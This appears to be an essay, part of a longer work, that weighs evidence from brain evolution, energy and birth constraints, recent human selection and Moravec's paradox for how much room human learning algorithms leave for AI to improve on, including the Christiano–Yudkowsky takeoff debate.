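How much the targets differ depends on why hominid brains grew. One long-standing answer is that they grew for social life, because primates in larger groups have more allies, rivals and relationships to keep track of. A brain shaped this way should be good at modelling people and might have to reuse that skill for other subjects. Some evidence for this comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, and only about one person in ten gets it. When Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the rule in 1982 to one about under-age drinking, nearly three-quarters of their students solved it. Leda Cosmides took results like this as evidence that people have evolved a special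 ability to detect cheats, though the drinking rule's familiarity could also explain the improvement.

Others think finding food was more important. Fruit ripens at different times in different places, and nuts, roots and insects are hidden or protected. Foraging should therefore favour memory, planning and reasoning about unseen causes, all of which are useful in research. The tracker and writer Louis Liebenberg has argued that science began with hunters who inferred an animal's movements from its tracks.

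Comparisons between primates do not settle whether social life or diet better explains brain size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that social life correlates with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found effects of both. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* cites primate studies in which eating fruit predicts brain size better than group size does. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a self-control experiment on 36 species, in which animals with more varied diets did better and group size made no difference. Most of this research uses whole-brain volume as a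 proxy for mental ability, which *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* criticises as imprecise.

A third group of researchers, including the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, emphasises learning from other people. Someone who copies a recipe for removing the poison from a root does best to copy every step, including those that seem pointless. This view predicts that people will be excellent students but much less good at working things out for themselves. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from a demonstration. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten had shown in 2005 that children copy useless steps in opening a transparent box, while chimpanzees skip them. Research requires learning from others as well as working things out, since scientists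 spend years learning what others found before they add anything.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, supports both the foraging and the cultural accounts with a mathematical model that reproduces the tripling of brain size. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* reports that difficult foraging and cumulative culture cause the growth in this model, and that cooperation and competition do not. The model has no direct selection for brain size. Brains grow because their size is genetically correlated with the development of egg-producing follicles in the ovary. This is only a model, but it shows that a trait can change greatly as a by-product of selection on something else. A lack of direct selection for research ability is therefore not enough to show that the ability stayed low.

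The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning evolved to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. On this view, people should be biased when they defend their own ideas and much better at judging other people's. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments as if they came from someone else, and more than half of those who did not notice rejected them. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that about 9% of individuals solved Wason's puzzle, against 75% of groups who could discuss it. If Mercier and Sperber are right, a lone human is poorly suited to research, and a group of people who criticise one another is much better suited. An AI that examined its own conclusions as critically as other people's would have an advantage, even without a better learning rule.

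### The jump from chimpanzees to humans

In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees because selection targets reproductive success rather than research ability. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes the argument at length. Chimpanzees gain little from being able to develop technology, do science or accumulate culture, so there may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at all three. Selection cannot favour a change for the benefits it will bring to distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even if the group gains a great deal. When these abilities did begin to affect fitness, they could improve quickly. Christiano concluded that the jump is weak evidence that AI will leap ahead in the same way, because developers try to make AI useful at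 every stage.

If this is right, it is some of the best evidence that research ability has room to improve because selection acts on reproductive success instead. Selection would have left large, easy gains in research ability unused for millions of years, and could be leaving others unused now.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Yudkowsky agreed that nothing had optimized humans or chimpanzees for generality, but thought this didn't explain the main fact, that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that can design a nuclear plant, with few genetic changes. Some small changes to a brain must therefore improve performance in a very wide range of subjects, which suggests there may be more such changes to find. But this also weakens the argument from different targets, because if skills carry over so well from handaxes to physics, it matters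 less that selection never favoured physics.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions whether chimpanzees were missing easy gains. It gives a 45% chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because selection did not directly favour it. Speaking is useless without a listener, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear. Yet animals have evolved altruism despite similar obstacles, probably by starting with relatives. Another 40% goes to the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal without better general and social abilities. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts for about ten copies on average, and at 95% it lasts for about twenty, so small gains in accuracy can suddenly make culture worthwhile. The remaining 15% goes to the possibility that cultural skills were too complex to evolve sooner. All three figures are very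 rough guesses. A reply in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that simple changes probably existed, since humans did evolve, and that the real question is whether AI researchers would overlook similar ones.

Individual brains may also have improved less than the jump suggests. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the jump largely to culture, which preserved what each generation had learned. Yudkowsky had accepted in 2013 that giving more credit to writing and large populations leaves less for better brains. But he doubted that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another.

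### Learning as the target itself

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that learning is useful for almost any goal, from finding food to choosing allies, so selection would favour a good learning rule under all the accounts of hominid evolution. Better learning also has disadvantages, but they do not depend on whether someone is learning about food or physics.

The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in 2010, arguing that humans evolved to live in a "cognitive niche", a term from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals can evolve new defences only over many generations, but people can invent a trap, a poison or a way of cooking within a lifetime. To do this, they need to understand how things work and share what they learn. On this view, general causal reasoning is part of what selection favoured, and people could extend it to abstract subjects by analogy, as when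 they speak of the force of an argument. Hunter-gatherers have lived in places as different as deserts and the Arctic, which fits this view well. It also fits the cultural account, because explorers have starved in places where local people lived comfortably on inherited knowledge.

People who do well on one kind of mental test also usually do better than average on others, and genetic variants associated with higher scores on one test tend to be associated with higher scores on others. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues found that a single shared factor accounted for about 58% of the genetic variance in scores on seven tests. By the Robertson–Price identity, selection for almost any of these abilities would have raised the rest, much as in the example with a genetic correlation of 0.5.

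These correlations describe how living people differ, so they may be a poor guide to what a better design could do. Mildly harmful mutations that impair the whole brain would make all abilities correlate, even if improving one ability beyond the normal range required changes that did nothing for the others. Abilities can also evolve separately. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* examined DNA from 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, spanning nearly 20,000 years. A genetic score for general cognition rose over that time, while a score based on DNA regions linked to language hardly changed.

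The argument from different targets is strong for exact calculation, impartial reasoning and an appetite for abstract problems, which probably did little for our ancestors' fitness. It is much weaker for the learning rule. But even a rule that selection favoured directly had to suit the experience available in one lifetime, much of it dangerous or hard to repeat. An AI can train on the records of millions of people and repeat an exercise as often as needed, and the best rule for those conditions may be quite different.

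## Energy, birth and growth as limits on the human brain

The human brain runs on whatever food people can find, takes many years to mature, and grows in a skull that has to pass through the birth canal. An AI in a data centre faces none of these limits, which is a common reason for expecting machines to surpass people. But limits on a brain's size and energy use are limits on hardware, so they are a reason to expect better learning algorithms only where they also ruled out a better way of learning.

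### What a brain costs to run

An adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its resting energy, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. A child's brain uses a much larger share. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) used brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood. The brain's share of resting energy was 52.5% in newborn boys and 59.8% in newborn girls, and peaked at about 66% at age four or five. At that age, the brain used about 43% of the child's total energy needs, which include energy for growth and activity.

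Despite this, humans seemed to burn no more energy at rest than an average mammal of the same weight. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, that a smaller gut had freed the energy for the larger brain. Aiello's *Brains and guts in human evolution* compares a 65-kilogram person with a typical primate of the same weight. The person's brain is 850 grams heavier and the gut 781 grams lighter. Brain tissue uses 11.2 watts per kilogram and gut tissue 12.2, so the extra brain tissue uses 9.5 watts, the same amount that the smaller gut saves. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that saving 9.5 watts there would mean losing 19 of a person's 27 kilograms of it. A small gut needs food that is easy to digest, so on this view a richer diet made it possible to fuel a large brain, whatever made one useful.

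The sums match remarkably well, but for only one species. Ana Navarrete and colleagues dissected mammals of 100 species and reported in 2011 that larger brains did not go with smaller guts, as National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?* describes. Larger brains went with less body fat, though not among the 23 primates. Aiello and Wheeler replied that they had proposed an explanation for humans, not a rule for all mammals. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues, 2024) looked for a trade-off within humans by scanning 70 young women of South Asian ancestry. Its best estimate was that a larger brain leads to less muscle and smaller organs elsewhere, but the margin of error included no effect, and the researchers could not measure the gut because it moves during a scan.

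Humans may not have needed to save energy to run a larger brain. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* explains that newer measurements, which follow labelled water through the body, show humans using more energy for their size than any other great ape. The difference from chimpanzees and bonobos is about 400 kilocalories a day (a kilocalorie is the "calorie" on food labels). A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain with 86 billion uses about 280 to 400 more than an ape's with 20 to 40 billion. The extra energy humans use is enough to supply this. *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans’ unique metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that humans evolved unusually high energy use both at rest and in activity.

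### Hours of feeding

An animal that burns more has to eat more, and the day is only so long. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how much brain a primate can afford on raw food. From data on 11 species, they estimated that a primate weighing M kilograms takes in 25.4 × M⁰·⁵²⁶ kilocalories per hour of feeding. Its body needs 70 × M⁰·⁷⁵ a day, and its brain needs 6 for every billion neurons. With N billion neurons, the hours of feeding required each day are

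H = (70 M⁰·⁷⁵ + 6N) / (25.4 M⁰·⁵²⁶).

A 70-kilogram human with 86 billion neurons needs about 1,690 kilocalories a day for the body and 516 for the brain. Getting that from an ape's diet, at 237 kilocalories an hour, would take 9.3 hours of feeding a day. With only 30 billion neurons, the same person would need 7.9 hours. Gorillas feed for about eight hours a day on average and sometimes for nearly ten. They could support few additional neurons, because energy needs rise faster with body weight than energy intake does. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that our ancestors could not have supported such large brains on an ape's diet, and that cooking removed this limit from *Homo erectus* onwards.

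Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, object that the intake formula comes from primates that live mostly on plants, while hominids who ate meat may have got far more energy per hour. At 500 kilocalories an hour, and with a more generous allowance for physical activity, their formula gives a modern human about six hours of feeding a day. They also point out that the earliest strong evidence of controlled fire is about 790,000 years old, roughly a million years after *Homo erectus* appeared. The dispute about cooking matters little for learning algorithms, because in both calculations the size of brain a hominid can sustain depends heavily on how much food it gets per hour, so the energy limit could loosen as hominids got better at finding food.

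### The obstetrical dilemma

Washburn proposed in 1960 that upright walking favours a narrow pelvis while a large brain favours a wide one. He argued that selection resolved this obstetrical dilemma by shifting birth earlier, when the baby's head still fits. Human newborns are indeed helpless, and their brains are less than a third of adult size.

Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's metabolism determines when birth happens instead. Human pregnancies are, if anything, long for a primate of our size. By the ninth month a mother burns about twice her normal resting amount of energy, which is close to the most people can sustain for months, and the fetus's needs are still rising steeply. On this view, birth comes when she can no longer meet the fetus's needs, and the pelvis may have adapted to the size of baby that mothers could feed.

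Obstructed labour is still fairly common, which is puzzling if the pelvis can adapt. In 2016, Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues proposed an explanation called the cliff-edge model. Larger newborns are more likely to survive, so fitness rises with the baby's size relative to the birth canal, up to an edge beyond which the baby no longer fits. Past that edge, fitness drops to zero without surgery. Selection pushes the average size towards the edge, and because babies vary, some are always beyond it. If each standard deviation of size added 5% to fitness, for example, the average would settle about two standard deviations below the edge, and about 2% of births would be obstructed. If each added 10%, about 4.5% would be obstructed. Mitteroecker's team used the model, rather than birth records, to predict that Caesarean sections, by saving these mothers and babies, had already raised the rate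 of mismatch by 10 to 20%, for example from 3% to between 3.3% and 3.6%.

Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, looked for trade-offs in the width of the birth canal using 31,115 X-ray scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found 180 places in the genome linked to seven measures of the pelvis. Wider birth canals were associated with slower walking, less back pain and more hip arthritis. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* adds that narrower canals were associated with fewer pelvic floor disorders but more obstructed labour and emergency Caesareans, and estimates that the canal's dimensions are 25% to 40% heritable.

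With a heritability of 30%, the birth canal could widen quickly. If mothers' canals averaged a tenth of a standard deviation wider than those of women in general, and there was no selection on fathers, the average width would increase by one standard deviation in about 1,700 years. The canal has evidently not kept widening at anything like that rate, so wider canals probably had costs that roughly cancelled the benefit. Which costs mattered is less clear, because hip arthritis mostly develops after people have had their children, and walking pace in modern Britain is a poor guide to survival on a savannah. The study found no sign that pregnancy had become shorter to ease birth, which fits Dunsworth's account better than Washburn's.

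Neither account sets a direct limit on the adult brain, because the brain can do more of its growing after birth.

### Slow growth and long wires

Kuzawa's team found that children gain weight most slowly at about the age when the brain uses the most energy, and that growth speeds up again as the brain's demand declines. They infer that the body grows slowly to free up energy for the brain. The correlation does not prove this, but a long childhood certainly gives children more time to die before they can reproduce. If 2% of children died each year, a mutation that let them mature a year sooner would raise the number who survived to have children by about 2%. An algorithm that learned the same skills from less experience might have allowed that, provided children need the years for learning and not only for growing. Slow growth therefore created selection pressure for faster learning.

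Even with unlimited food, a larger brain would have slower connections. Signals between distant neurons travel along thin fibres called axons. Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster, so speed rises roughly with the square root of width. If a brain doubled in volume, distances across it would grow by 26%, and each axon would have to be about 59% thicker to keep the delays the same. Each longer, thicker axon would use twice the energy and take up more than three times the space, which would push everything further apart again. As a compromise, larger brains have longer delays, devote more of their volume to wiring, and divide into specialised areas with fewer long connections between them.

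Making the parts smaller has limits too. Neurons produce their signals with protein valves that sometimes open by accident. The thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. But a limit may apply to only one design. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains do, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain. Most primate neurons stay small, and the human brain fits the same number into 1.4 kilograms.

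González-Forero's models of hominid brain growth combine several of these limits. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* explains that each modelled female consists of brain, reproductive and other tissue, and that the energy a tissue consumes has to cover both its growth and its upkeep. The brain also acquires skills, which bring in more energy. An early version, in *A model for brain life history evolution*, produced adult brains and bodies of ancient human size with maternal care as the only social interaction. Large brains evolved in this version when getting food took a lot of skill and the brain needed a lot of energy to maintain skills. If human brains evolved this way, a more efficient way of storing skills might have produced a smaller brain.

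### Whether the limits bind

Yudkowsky doubts that human heads are already as large as birth allows. Some people have unusually large heads, and their mothers survived giving birth to them. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than ours. He infers that selection has not strongly favored larger brains in very recent evolutionary history.

The existence of people with large heads is weak evidence that birth doesn't limit brain size. In the cliff-edge model, most babies with above-average heads fit through the birth canal, but the sharp drop in fitness when a head is too large to fit still keeps the average down. We should also expect no selection for larger brains wherever the drawbacks of a larger brain balance its benefits, even if a slightly larger brain would be very useful.

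Neanderthals are better evidence that these limits on brain size were not absolute. Cornélio's team lists their brain volumes as 1,200 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, against 1,250 to 1,400 for modern humans, though Neanderthals were heavier, which could account for some of the difference. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* reports that females had larger birth canals than males, as in our species, so they probably had similar difficulties giving birth. They still bore and fed children whose brains became at least as large as ours. This shows there was room for perhaps another 10% of brain volume, but it doesn't show there was room for a brain several times as large.

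It is also unclear how much a 10% larger brain would help. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ. If brain size caused the whole correlation, a brain one standard deviation larger would add 4.5 IQ points, but he warns that childhood nutrition and disease could affect both. He also notes that some people already have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent.

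### Better algorithms and brain size

Yudkowsky also considers how a better algorithm would affect brain size. Suppose a mutation lets people think just as well while the brain uses 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If thinking more would hardly help them, selection will shrink the brain and the saved energy will go to something else, such as the immune system. But if thinking more is valuable, the mutation increases the benefit of each additional neuron relative to the energy it uses, and the brain may grow. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can increase total spending on lighting because people light more rooms.

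A more efficient learning algorithm can favor a larger brain, a smaller one, or no change in size, depending on how the benefit grows with the work the brain does. In a simple model, a brain uses energy E, which stands for its size, and does aE units of useful work, where a is the efficiency of its algorithm. Each unit of energy reduces fitness by c. If the benefit of the work is its square root, fitness is √(aE) − cE, which is highest at E = a/(4c²), so doubling the efficiency doubles the best brain size. If the benefit is the logarithm of the work, the best size is 1/c at any efficiency. If the animal needs only a fixed amount of work, doubling the efficiency halves the brain.

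Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominid brains that larger brains kept improving cognition and that better cognition kept improving fitness. That is reasonable, but he also thinks the algorithms improved a great deal, and brain growth is poor evidence of that. In the square-root case, halving the fitness lost per unit of energy makes the best brain four times as large with no change in the algorithm. Meat or cooking could have had this effect, and culture could have had a similar one by making thought more useful.

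His main reason for crediting better algorithms is that organs can change size quickly under strong selection. If a fourfold enlargement of an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, he argues, it would have happened much sooner. But it could not have happened sooner if hominids could not feed such a brain until their diet improved. The tighter the energy limit was, the weaker his argument is.

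### Room for hardware and room for algorithms

A large AI data centre uses more than ten million times as much power as a brain. An AI might therefore learn faster than a person simply because it is bigger, and this advantage can be mistaken for a better algorithm. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that larger language models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, even though the learning rule was the same.

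The energy limit does constrain the learning algorithm if a better one would have used more energy. By the feeding-time formula, a learning rule that raised the brain's consumption by 10% would have required a 70-kilogram human to feed for about 13 more minutes a day, which much better learning could easily justify. A rule that doubled consumption would have added 2.2 hours to the 9.3 already required. Such a rule might need a second set of fibres to carry error signals, or replay each experience thousands of times. Hominids eating raw food could hardly have supplied that much extra energy, whereas engineers can, so the energy limit may also have limited learning.

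Scarcity would, however, have favored better learning rules that needed no extra energy. A rule that learned equally well on 10% less energy would have saved the same 13 minutes, or about 2% of a person's food. If a tenth of that saving turned into extra offspring, the advantage would be 0.2%, which is 40 times the drift barrier for an effective population size of 10,000. Hunger and long childhoods made efficient learning valuable, so selection is unlikely to have missed a rule that used less energy or learned faster, if small steps could reach it.

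## How recent language and abstract reasoning are

Natural selection may have done badly on the newest parts of the brain, even if it did well on the oldest. Hans Moravec made this argument in *Mind Children* (1988). Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so selection has had time to organise large parts of the brain for both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec expected it to be crude. People don't notice how crude it is because they compare themselves with other people. It should therefore be easier to build machines that reason than machines that walk, a pattern that AI researchers call Moravec's paradox.

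The idea came from a surprise in robotics that Moravec (1991) describes in *The Universal Robot*. By the early 1970s, programs could solve problems in logic and calculus about as well as first-year college students. But when researchers connected computers to cameras and robot arms, even the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec later estimated that copying the work of one retina would take a billion calculations per second, as many as a leading supercomputer could do. By contrast, computers are much faster than people at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

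Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that a skill must also have mattered for reproduction. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage if nobody else is, so selection on it was probably weak until human culture began to grow rapidly. Erdil also suggests judging how well evolution optimized a skill by the gap between average and excellent performers. Strong selection should have left people with similar abilities, so a large gap suggests poor optimization. The best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones, while nearly everyone walks well. This test is unreliable, though, because David Houle found in 1992 that traits closely tied to fitness, such as the number of eggs a fly lays, vary more relative to their average than body measurements do. Erdil also concedes that extra time for evolution doesn't help if it finds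 a good design early.

### When language began

Nobody can date abstract reasoning directly, so most of the evidence concerns language. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues argue in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (2025) that people had the capacity for language by about 135,000 years ago. Every human population has language, and all languages are built in similar ways, so the capacity probably dates from before populations separated. The earliest known split separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from those of everyone else. Miyagawa's team collected 15 genetic studies of this split. The nine that used whole genomes gave a median date of 136,000 years ago, while three that used DNA inherited only from mothers gave 110,000. The team settled on 135,000, give or take 20,000.

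This date is meant as the latest possible one, and language could be much older. But later improvements could also have reached everyone, because separated populations can still interbreed. If an allele gives a 1% advantage, each carrier who joins a new population has about a 2% chance of starting a line that takes over, so fifty such migrants would be enough on average.

Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson argued in 2013 that Neanderthals had language, which would make it about half a million years old. Neanderthals had the same version of FOXP2, a protein involved in speech, as people today. In 2021 Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues reconstructed Neanderthal ears from scans of fossils and concluded that these ears were about as well tuned to speech as ours. Both findings are compatible with language, but neither shows whether Neanderthals had grammar.

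Archaeologists also look for symbols, such as the engraved pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa, which are about 77,000 years old. Miyagawa's team accepts that Neanderthals sometimes buried their dead and decorated their bodies, but argues that such behaviour became routine only in our species, after about 100,000 years ago, and that language came first and triggered the change. Many archaeologists think instead that modern behaviour built up gradually. Symbols are poor evidence of how brains evolved, because body paint rarely survives and people invented writing only about 5,000 years ago without needing a new kind of brain.

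### What selection could do in 4,800 generations

If language is 135,000 years old, it has existed for about 4,800 generations of 28 years, or 5,400 of 25. A new mutation with a 1% advantage takes about 1,840 generations to spread through a population of 10,000, so only two or three could have spread one after another in that time. Half a million years would allow about ten. Each mutation also had to arise first, and at the rates given earlier, a particular one-letter change had only about a 2% chance of arising and starting to spread within 4,800 generations. If better reasoning needed several new parts, each useful only once the previous one was common, selection has barely begun to produce it.

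But many genes can change at the same time. If selection raised an ability by 0.001 standard deviations per generation, it would rise by 4.8 standard deviations over 4,800 generations, as long as new mutations kept supplying variation. The average person would then be at a level that only about one person in a million reached at the start.

Ancient DNA shows how fast selection can change a population. Akbari and colleagues found that strong selection affected many hundreds of alleles in West Eurasia during the last 10,000 years. That is about 360 generations, enough for an allele with a 1% advantage to rise in frequency from 10% to about 80%. Scores that combine alleles to predict traits such as body fat changed by about one standard deviation. By contrast, earlier research found that new mutations rarely spread to everyone during most of human evolution. This suggests that selection worked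 mainly on differences that already existed.

Much of this recent selection probably had little to do with thinking. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* reports that the 479 variants with the clearest signs of selection are disproportionately ones that affect immune traits. Farming and dense settlements spread infectious diseases, so selection over the last 10,000 years may be a poor guide to selection over the 125,000 years before. The rise in the genetic score for intelligence tests is at most weak evidence of continuing selection on the brain.

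### Human genes in mice

The human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee's at two positions. In 2009 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues gave mice both human changes to test their effects. The pups' ultrasonic calls changed slightly, and neurons in the striatum, a region involved in forming habits, grew longer branches and had more adaptable synapses. In 2014 Christiane Schreiweis and colleagues found that such mice learned a maze faster than ordinary mice when they could use both landmarks and a habitual turn, but no faster when they could use only one of these. The human version seems to speed up the change from deliberate choice to habit, which could also help a child learn to speak fluently.

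SRGAP2C, a partial copy of an older gene, appeared in our ancestors about 2.4 million years ago. It makes synapses mature more slowly and increases their number. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported that mice with this gene in their cortical neurons had more connections between areas of the cortex and were better at learning a task that required telling sensations apart.

The third gene, NOVA1, helps control how neurons edit the RNA copies of their genes. In nearly all living people, its protein differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid. When Yoko Tajima and colleagues put the human version into mice in 2025, the pups' calls to their mothers and the adult males' courtship calls changed.

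Only the NOVA1 change is known to have spread after our ancestors separated from those of Neanderthals. The two genes that improved learning in mice are much older than Moravec's 100,000 years, and they seem to adjust existing synapses and circuits rather than replace the learning rule. The experiments show that a single genetic change can make an animal learn some things faster. Selection might have failed to produce an easy improvement in mice, but the change could also harm them outside a laboratory, and nobody measured how many offspring such mice would raise in the wild.

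### New skills on an old brain

Moravec's argument is strongest if abstract thought has its own machinery. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved human brain tissue, counted the cell nuclei, and found an average of 86 billion neurons per brain. Based on other primates, a brain of that size should have about 93 billion, so by this measure the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. We can't tell from a neuron count how synapses change, but a very different learning rule would be more surprising in a brain that otherwise follows the primate pattern. If humans inherited their learning rule from earlier primates, natural selection had tens of millions of years to refine it before anyone spoke.

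People may also find language easy because languages adapted to human brains, as Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 2008. Languages change much faster than genes, so genes would be unlikely to adapt to any particular grammar before it changed. Words and constructions that children find hard to learn, however, tend to disappear. Simon Kirby and colleagues demonstrated the effect in the same year. They taught volunteers made-up words for moving coloured shapes, then taught the next volunteers whatever the previous ones had produced. After ten rounds, the languages had become easier to learn. In one experiment, parts of the words had come to stand for colour, shape and movement, although no participant had intended this.

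Earlier generations unintentionally simplified language for later learners, so the brain can handle it well without having had much time to evolve for it. But this also makes fluency weaker evidence of a good learning algorithm.

Reading is a clearer case, because writing is too recent for selection to have built brain circuits specifically for reading. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that reading takes over circuits that evolved for recognising objects and faces, and that arithmetic takes over older circuits for quantity and space. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues scanned adults who had learned to read in childhood, later or not at all. In readers, one patch of the left visual cortex responded strongly to words, and its response to faces was slightly weaker than in non-readers. Reading therefore benefits from hundreds of millions of years of selection on vision.

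Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Moravec's. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he grants that evolution probably gave people a large head start in vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because even a five-year-old recognises cars well. But mathematics and coding did not exist until recently, so if people learn them quickly and reliably, he argues, it is probably because the brain has a better general way of learning than AI systems do.

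Moravec and Sutskever could both be right, because they are talking about different things. People may be slow and error-prone at mathematics compared with what is possible, yet learn it from remarkably few examples. Moravec's argument then suggests that human reasoning could be improved, while Sutskever's suggests that the human learning algorithm is already good.

Sutskever's argument still has gaps. If Dehaene is right, evolution prepared people for mathematics indirectly, and teachers have also spent centuries making it easier to learn. Sutskever suggests another inherited advantage in the same interview. He describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. Emotions may give people a general sense of whether they are doing well, which would help them learn a completely new skill. Evolution would have supplied that sense, but it is separate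 from the rule by which synapses change. The human learning algorithm could also be better than that of the AI of 2025 and still be far from the best possible.

### Thinking at ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion bits per second. This slowness might seem to support Moravec. A good typist produces ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studies it for 5.5 seconds. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so the champion absorbs about 12 bits per second. Other tasks in their survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

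Evolution may partly explain why people think about only one thing at a time. The first brains guided animals towards food, and an animal in one place needs to choose only one direction at a time. If human thought reuses this machinery, people may have inherited the same limit. It would be a serious handicap, since a chess player who could examine a thousand lines of play at once would have a huge advantage. The limit would then be a case of path dependence, but so far this is only a plausible explanation.

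The 10-bit figure measures how quickly a person determines the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. A typist who hits a key slightly harder produces the same text, so the difference in force isn't counted. The figure also leaves out the work the brain does to choose each letter, which may be enormous.

A low rate can make human learning look better. At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person would absorb about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, by the age of 20. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that is about 14,000 times as much as the person absorbed. But the comparison understates what people learn from if their brains also learn from the rest of what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister doubt that brains learn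 much this way. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes gained only about two bits from adapting to them, because the angles the kittens saw covered 40 degrees instead of 180. This calculation counts only one change in what the kittens' brains expected and leaves out everything else they learned to see.

Zheng and Meister also estimate that the brain's synapses could hold 50 terabytes, about 10,000 times as much as a person could inherit and learn in a century. They conclude that the brain has enough capacity to use a learning rule that stores information inefficiently. This is a sign of waste, but the spare capacity may help a brain learn from fewer examples, as extra size helps language models do.

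### Proofs and laundry

Events have mostly followed the order Moravec expected. In 1991 he forecast that reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" in about 40 years. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the same month. In 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would automate abstract mathematics and research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

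Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots, able to cook and clean bathrooms, between 2000 and 2010, but they have taken much longer. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that companies shipped 16,500 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Most humanoids are still showpieces, research machines or early factory and warehouse workers. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, warns that a person with a remote control usually operates the robots in videos of backflips and dancing. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls laundry the real test. Robots may be getting closer to general household work. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that the company Figure has introduced a model meant to carry skills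 over to unfamiliar homes and objects.

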